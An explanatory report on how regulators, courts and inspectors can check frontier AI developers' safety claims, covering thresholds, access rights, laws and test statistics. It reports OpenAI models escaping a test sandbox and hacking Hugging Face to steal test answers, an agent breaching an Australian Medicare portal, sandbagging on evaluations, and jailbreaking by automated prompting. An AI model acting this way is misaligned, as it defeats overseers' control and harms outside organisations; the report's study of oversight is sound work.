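# How well judges, regulators and inspectors can evaluate technical AI safety claims

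## What is being claimed, and who has to judge it

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that the risk from one of its models is below some level, or that a safeguard on the model works. The claims with the highest stakes come from frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make safety claims when they decide to train a model, release it or keep it running, and support them with test results and written arguments.

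At first, companies published such claims voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require some of this documentation, and officials have to decide whether to believe it. Judges will have to do the same in disputes that reach court. A reviewer, meaning anyone outside the developer's team who must judge a claim, starts at a disadvantage because the developer has the model, most of the data and many of the people who understand both.

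### One claim and its parts

AI developers publish claims much like "this model does not give a novice serious help with a bioweapon". In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a model less capable than the company's best, Anthropic described the model's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as "limited". Uplift means the extra help a model gives beyond what a person could manage without it. Before anyone can check whether a model gives a novice serious help, someone has to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is serious, and what the help is measured against.

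A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer has committed to take further measures, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1, the company's threshold for novices. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

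Other companies use different baselines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the definitions. OpenAI measures a novice who has the model against a novice who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same results and truthfully make opposite claims about it.

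An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. The most direct evaluation of the novice claim is an uplift trial, a controlled experiment on people. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes one in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had the internet and no Claude model, while another had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is 2.53 times the control score, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set. All the participants still made critical errors.

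Opus 4's measured ratio was below the 2.8 threshold. But a margin of 13 points either way means the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control group, so the trial did not settle whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic gave the model its stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, and reported the Opus 4 result instead. It reasoned that the expensive trials are most useful for weaker models, where the right level of protection is still in doubt.

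Automated tests are cheaper, and Anthropic ran three for Mythos 5.1:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mark that Anthropic treats as notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the average of human experts |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of gene-synthesis firms | met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | all 10 pathogens |

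Anthropic puts little weight on the third result, although it looks reassuring. The company doubts that the score predicts whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test.

All these numbers depend on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability. A released model refuses many dangerous questions, so testing it measures its refusals as much as its knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, though even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Testers can also give a model better tools, or let it try a task five times and keep the best score, as Anthropic did for one of the virology tasks in its February report. Weak elicitation understates the risk, because a model may score low only because nobody tried very hard to bring out its ability. High scores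 are hard to get by accident, but a claim that a model is incapable of something rests on low scores.

By September 2026 Anthropic no longer argued that its best models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. It wrote that Mythos 5.1 may well cross the CB-1 threshold and treated the model as if it did. Its safety claim then depended mainly on safeguards. Classifiers, programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and only vetted users can have them relaxed. As of February Anthropic was paying outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the classifiers that works across many questions. Security controls protect the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) from theft. With these safeguards in place, the company judged the catastrophic risk to be low, though "still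 not negligible".

The claim is now that the model might help a novice, but a novice will not be able to get that help out of it. Checking the original claim requires biologists, while checking this one requires people who are good at breaking into software.

The last part is the argument that connects the tests and safeguards to the conclusion that the risk is low. It goes roughly as follows. A novice would need months to make a biological weapon, so one lucky answer is not enough. The classifiers stop nearly all sustained attempts, and the company finds and fixes widely known jailbreaks before they can do much harm. Only trusted users can use the model without classifiers, and few attackers could steal it.

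One of those steps turned out to be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's August disclosure that the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The February report had described exemptions for up to 10,000 staff at a life sciences company, for government users with security clearances and for a few hundred others, but it did not account for the contractors. Anthropic searched the old transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

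The problem lay in an assumption about who could access the model. It did not make any of the February test scores wrong, so a reviewer could have rechecked them all and still missed it.

### The documents

A developer usually spreads the parts of a claim over several documents. The thresholds are in its safety framework, a company-wide policy on which dangers to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. The developer publishes the test results in a system card with each new model; the card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every few months, in which it assesses abilities and safeguards together for all its models, including those that only its own staff use.

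A safety case is more demanding than any of these. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the authors divide it into four components:

- the objective, for example that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million (their illustration);
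- the argument that the system meets the objective;
- the evidence for each step of the argument;
- the scope, meaning the users, safeguards and period for which the argument holds.

The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Showing that the developer followed its own framework is not enough. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to explain in the safety case why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, and to justify its choice of thresholds as part of that explanation.

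Developers need to justify their thresholds because they can change them. Anthropic used to define its threshold for novel weapons by whether a model could "significantly help" people who want to make them. In 2026 it changed the test to whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledges that its models may give significant help but says they do not meet the new definition. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader who saw only "below the threshold" in two successive reports would not know that the definition had changed.

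A threshold stated in words can also leave unclear what result would cross it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but complained that nobody had made clear how high the numbers would have to go to trigger it.

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues argue that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. The open problems they list include how to word the top claim and how far to trust capability tests. The closest public equivalent may be the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The section sets out its case on models that act against their developers' intentions as eight numbered claims, some with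 sub-claims, so a critic can at least say which step is weak.

### What four laws require

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the most advanced models, they must also run evaluations, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

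California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

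These duties leave developers considerable discretion. The passage of SB 53 that METR quotes requires a developer to define and assess thresholds, but only those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company picks them. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is somewhat stricter. Its signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

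### Three kinds of reviewer

A regulator decides whether a developer has complied with the law. The clearest example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, access a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask for the model to be withdrawn from the market. WSGR put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Compliance is different from safety, since a developer might file every document on time for a dangerous model or miss a deadline on a harmless one.

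An inspector or test institute establishes facts. AISI tests models for the British government but has no power to regulate. Its US counterpart, here called CAISSI, is a testing centre in the Commerce Department that was named CAISI until autumn 2026. Private bodies such as METR do similar work. Inspectors answer narrower questions than regulators do, such as whether a skilled attacker can get past the classifiers in a week. AISI appears to be good at answering that question. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's August disclosures that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are.

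A judge rules on a safety claim when someone has sued or a company is contesting a regulator's order, and hears the evidence that the two sides choose to bring. The court has to decide the case, even if scientists could leave the question open for years. In an ordinary American civil case, the test is whether a fact is more likely true than not. That test is hard to apply to a claim that some event has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year.

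One body can hold two of these roles. In some industries the regulator both examines the safety case and makes the decision that depends on it.

### What it means to evaluate well

A reviewer can err by passing an unsound claim or rejecting a sound one. A claim is sound if the risk is below the stated level or the safeguard works. Together, the rates of these two errors determine how far an approval can be trusted.

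Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 100 claims, of which 80 are sound. A reviewer who approves 90% of the sound claims and 50% of the unsound ones will approve 72 sound claims and 10 unsound ones. Approval then raises an onlooker's confidence in a claim from 80% to about 88% (72 of 82). If the reviewer still approves 90% of the sound claims but only 10% of the unsound ones, confidence rises to about 97% (72 of 74).

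In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are sound, *s* the share of sound claims that the reviewer passes and *u* the share of unsound claims that the reviewer passes, then

confidence after approval = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

Approval multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by *s*/*u*. This factor is 1.8 in the first case and 9 in the second. A reviewer who approves every claim has a factor of 1, so their approval is no evidence that a claim is sound.

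| Sound claims passed | Unsound claims passed | Approved, of 100 | Confidence after approval | Sound claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 82 | 88% | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 74 | 97% | 8 |
| 50% | 5% | 41 | 98% | 40 |

The last row shows a reviewer who is merely harsh. An approval from this reviewer is hardly stronger evidence than one from the reviewer in the row above, but this reviewer wrongly rejects five times as many claims. Each wrong rejection could lead a company to hold back a useful model. Which error matters more depends on the claim. If the danger is a pandemic, most people would accept quite a few mistaken rejections to avoid one mistaken approval.

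The true rates for AI safety claims are unknown, and they are hard to measure because when a reviewer wrongly approves a claim about a rare disaster, usually nothing happens. Anthropic later said that its February verdict had been too favourable. Outsiders learned of the error from that statement, and there was no sign that anyone had been harmed. The 80% is also a guess, and changing it changes the answer considerably. If only half of all claims were sound, approval by the more lenient reviewer would leave confidence in a claim at about 64%.

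Reviewers also need to be quick, because a verdict is useful only while there is still a decision to make. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It released the next version on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A reviewer who took three months to evaluate the September claims would have finished about three weeks after the new version came out.

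## Getting access to documents, models and premises

To check a safety claim, a reviewer first needs the evidence for it, and the developer holds most of that evidence. The table shows what a reviewer could check at each level of access, using the example claim that a novice cannot use a model to get serious help with a bioweapon.

| Access to | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
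| Published reports | whether the argument holds together and fits the developer's framework | results and doubts that the developer left out |
| Internal documents | whether the public version is a fair summary | whether practice matches the paperwork |
| The released model, by asking it questions | whether the safeguards stop a determined user | what the model could do without them |
| A version without safeguards, or the model's internals | the model's full ability | how the company trained it and who uses it |
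| Staff, in interviews | how people reached a judgement and where they disagreed | whatever they do not know or will not tell |
| The premises and internal systems | whether the safeguards are running and staff follow the rules | whatever nobody recorded |

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. A test institute can have a model with every safeguard removed and still know nothing about how it was trained, while a lawyer can have years of internal emails but no access to the model.

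### What each level adds

Someone comparing Anthropic's published reports could have noticed that the company had reworded its threshold for novel weapons, but could not have learned that the classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms, because the February report left those platforms out.

Internal documents can also contain more doubt than the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied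 a factor of 1.97.

The difference affected the verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public sentence was not false, but it gave readers little indication of how close the judgment was.

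To test safeguards, a reviewer needs to use the model, but an ordinary account is enough, as is an API, the interface through which programs send a model text and receive its answers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes four experts at AISI asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. This level of access can be enough to prove that a safeguard fails, but proving that one works is much harder, since a longer or cleverer attack might have succeeded.

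To test a claim that a model lacks some ability, a reviewer needs a version that does not refuse requests. Deeper access can include the model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and its raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Companies often show users only a summary of that reasoning. In a pilot that METR began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A reviewer with the raw text can look for places where a model remarks that it is probably in a test.

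Interviews help when the data could mean several things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's labour on a single question. It drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

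METR could publish its main findings freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers catch up. Although METR moved up several levels of access, everyone else still has to trust METR.

### The European Commission's powers

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office has been able to use them since 2 August 2026:

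- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. A company that ignores the request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so.
- Under Article 93 it can require the company to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

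The law sets conditions on the second power. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the documents are not enough to show whether a company has complied, or when the AI Office is investigating a large-scale risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the board on which the member states sit.

The Act mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a longer list. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

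It also lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. Otherwise the company could read their questions, work out what they were testing, and prepare. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it could count against many of the people who know these models best, because they learned about them by testing them for the developers. Christoph says there are already few qualified independent evaluators.

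None of these articles expressly lets officials enter a company's offices. The EU's Digital Services Act does give the Commission that power over large online platforms. An evaluator under the AI Act might therefore have an employee's login but no right to work in the company's offices or interview the engineer who wrote the log.

On its help pages for the Act, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogue probably gets documents faster from a willing company. But it also lets the company decide what to offer, and an official who has seen only that material may not know what else to demand.

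### Agreements, subpoenas and court orders

American and British testers get access to models mostly by agreement with developers. CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover testing before and after a model's release and allow it in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

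These terms give broad access to models. CAISI has been able to test unreleased systems for years, while the AI Office had no power to demand access before August. But the agreements do not oblige a company to hold back a model that tests badly, and a company that dislikes the testing can stop cooperating. The same is true in Britain, where the memoranda the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are expressly not legally binding and AISI has no power to compel anyone.

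Courts can compel the disclosure of documents. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, in proportion to what is at stake, and can subpoena them from outsiders. Many regulators can issue subpoenas too. If a company objects that the material is secret, the court will usually issue a confidentiality order rather than block the request. For source code, the order may allow only named lawyers and approved experts to read it, on a computer without an internet connection, and limit how many pages they can print. Similarly, in EU fining proceedings, the accused company's outside lawyers and experts can read secret documents from the Commission's file that the company itself may not see.

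*The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, shows how awkward it can be to examine a company's data on machines the company controls. OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two of its virtual machines. In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

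Court disclosure can reveal more than any test agreement, including emails in which staff argued about a risk. But it tends to come late, because somebody has to sue first and the case has to survive early attempts to dismiss it. By the time an expert reads the documents, the developer may have replaced the model several times. Confidentiality orders can then stop the expert from sharing what they learn with regulators and the public.

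### How access has worked so far

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. But at the end of July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled in recent months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission had promised a blueprint for structured access.

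In June a US export order shut down some versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that early testers such as Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept the preview version, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

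A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos model (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had published the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, so access also varied by company. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its access did not establish what the AI Office could get.

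AISI's access is also limited, despite its good relations with developers. According to The Star, its researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their best models. When a model behaves well in a test, researchers without the training records cannot easily tell whether the developer had trained it on similar exercises, in which case the good behaviour might not carry over to other situations.

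Reviewers have also learned of serious incidents late, or from the wrong source. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web, they were trying to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained, "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect only days later.

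*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Hugging Face break-in became an early test of the Commission's new powers. By mid-October the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use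 of their models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an accident during internal testing. If that argument succeeds, the AI Office's powers will be weakest at the stage where the Hugging Face incident began.

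### Inspecting a laboratory

A reviewer on site could check things that no amount of questioning the model would reveal. Four kinds of record look most useful:

- *Logs.* An inspector could list every service that runs the model and compare it with the list of services that produce classifier records. The contractors' platforms would have been on the first list and missing from the second, for eleven months.
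- *Security.* The inspector could check who is able to copy the weights, and whether a test environment that should be sealed has any route to the internet.
- *Incident records.* Comparing the internal list of incidents with the reports that regulators received would expose a delay like the one in Australia, though only if the company had noticed the incident itself.
- *The safety framework.* Dated test results and minutes would show whether staff ran the promised tests before the release decision or after it.

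Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside required risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development.

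Anthropic has started giving such access without waiting for a law. *An update on independent evaluators*, which it published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. The company says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report reasoned conclusions.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), describes the access Anthropic gave six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.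 These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for METR's November assessment, in which the company could redact anything that was not already public.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That seems right about the current arrangement, and it is a good reason to put embedded evaluators into law, as Amodei now proposes. It is a weaker reason to think that METR will learn nothing useful in the meantime.

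Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Nuclear power shows in more detail what a legal right of access involves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, generally at least two to a site. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, the plant's owner must give them rent-free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to regular employees' access. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The NRC pays the inspectors and reassigns them after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

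An AI inspector with the same rights could watch a release decision as it happened, and the company could not end the arrangement after a bad report. But resident inspectors can miss serious problems. The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during the several years in which leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin steel lining was still holding back the pressure. In its own review, the NRC concluded that it, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier warnings from other reactors.

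### The inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010, had easy access to the facilities it oversaw. The law required it to inspect every offshore facility at least once a year and to make surprise visits. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

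*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential National Commission that investigated the disaster, found that MMS had conflicting jobs and too little expertise. MMS leased out the seabed, collected the government's revenue from it and policed safety, and the revenue tended to come first. An Interior Department review, whose survey of inspectors the Commission used, counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. Each inspector had to visit about one facility a week just to meet the minimum of one inspection a year. On the Pacific coast, 5 inspectors covered 23 facilities.

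Almost half of the inspectors surveyed at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated US offshore drilling, did not believe they had received enough training. MMS had no certification programme or exam for them, although another bureau in the same department certified its own oil and gas inspectors. MMS inspectors could go anywhere on a rig, but some said that they relied on the company's representatives to explain the technology there. Someone inspecting an AI system who needs the developer's engineers to explain a log would be in much the same position.

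The agency's office staff were no better placed. Days before the blowout, BP asked to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well, 3,300 feet below the sea floor. According to the Commission, MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

On the last evening the crew ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept climbing back, at one point to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew convinced themselves that the cause was harmless and carried on. MMS rules did not require the test or specify how to interpret it, so an inspector who was present would have had no official standard for calling it a failure.

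## Checking a developer's test results

The crew on the Deepwater Horizon ran a sensible test and misread it. A reviewer can misread a developer's results in the same way, and the results themselves may be misleading. It makes sense to check a test's design before its statistics, because more runs don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Hacking offers the best examples because outside testers published a lot about it in 2026.

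### What the test measures

Testers can't let a model attack a real power company, so they use a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if a model would need to be able to do the proxy to do the real thing. If the model could cause the same damage by another route, a low score is weak evidence of safety. They think testers can sometimes rule out other routes when the danger is human misuse, if the testers understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no way yet to rule them out for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human would take.

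AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview used two kinds of proxy. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, but a real attack involves dozens of linked steps, so AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

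These results supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance, but they did not show whether it could break into a well-run company. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

Low scores need the same scrutiny. Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The failure is therefore little evidence of how well the model can attack such systems.

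The highest achievable score on a test may also be below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real software flaws to run its own code on a target. Its creators told the research group Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can be used this way. A model that scores 60% may therefore have solved nearly all the solvable tasks, and a reader who assumed 100% was possible would badly underrate it.

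### How hard the testers tried

A reviewer who reads that a model could not do something should ask what resources the testers gave it. AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens (short chunks of text) in each attempt on The Last Ones. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a better-funded attacker could probably succeed in more than 3 in 10 attempts. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear in tests and even how fast AI appears to progress.

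Somebody also has to read the logs of failed runs. Otherwise, a run that ended because a tool broke will count as evidence that the model lacks the ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts (logs of what a model did in each run). The reviewers found refusals and tool faults.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers can adequately elicit a model's dangerous capabilities, because they can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Elicitation is harder when a model deliberately does badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had designed these tests to push the model to evade monitoring, so the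 results are much stronger evidence that it can sandbag than that it does so in practice.

Reviewers have some ways to counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team prepared models that sandbagged and another tried to detect them with ten methods. Briefly training a model on correct answers was the most dependable way to restore its full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. It also requires a level of access that few reviewers have.

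Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify all such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. The list seems clearly worth having, but the halt would be drastic because, by their own account, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous models.

The reviewer should also check that the model tested is the model in use. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes results that AISI reported in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which had defeated the earlier version, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. The findings AISI published six days after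 the announcement therefore appear to describe a weaker model than the one already in use. AISI's speed was valuable, but a reader who relied only on the April findings would have underestimated the risk.

### How many runs

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and a developer tests it *n* times without seeing a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

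(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
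| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, and even a perfect system would have produced the same clean record, but the developer has not shown that the rate is lower. The 3 rises to about 4.7 if the test had one failure and about 6.3 if it had two. Buhl and colleagues use the example of a claim that the yearly chance of disaster is below one in ten million. Testing alone cannot support a claim like that, because it would take about 30 million years without a disaster.

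Small samples are also a problem when the model succeeds. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would occur roughly a quarter of the time. The change from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

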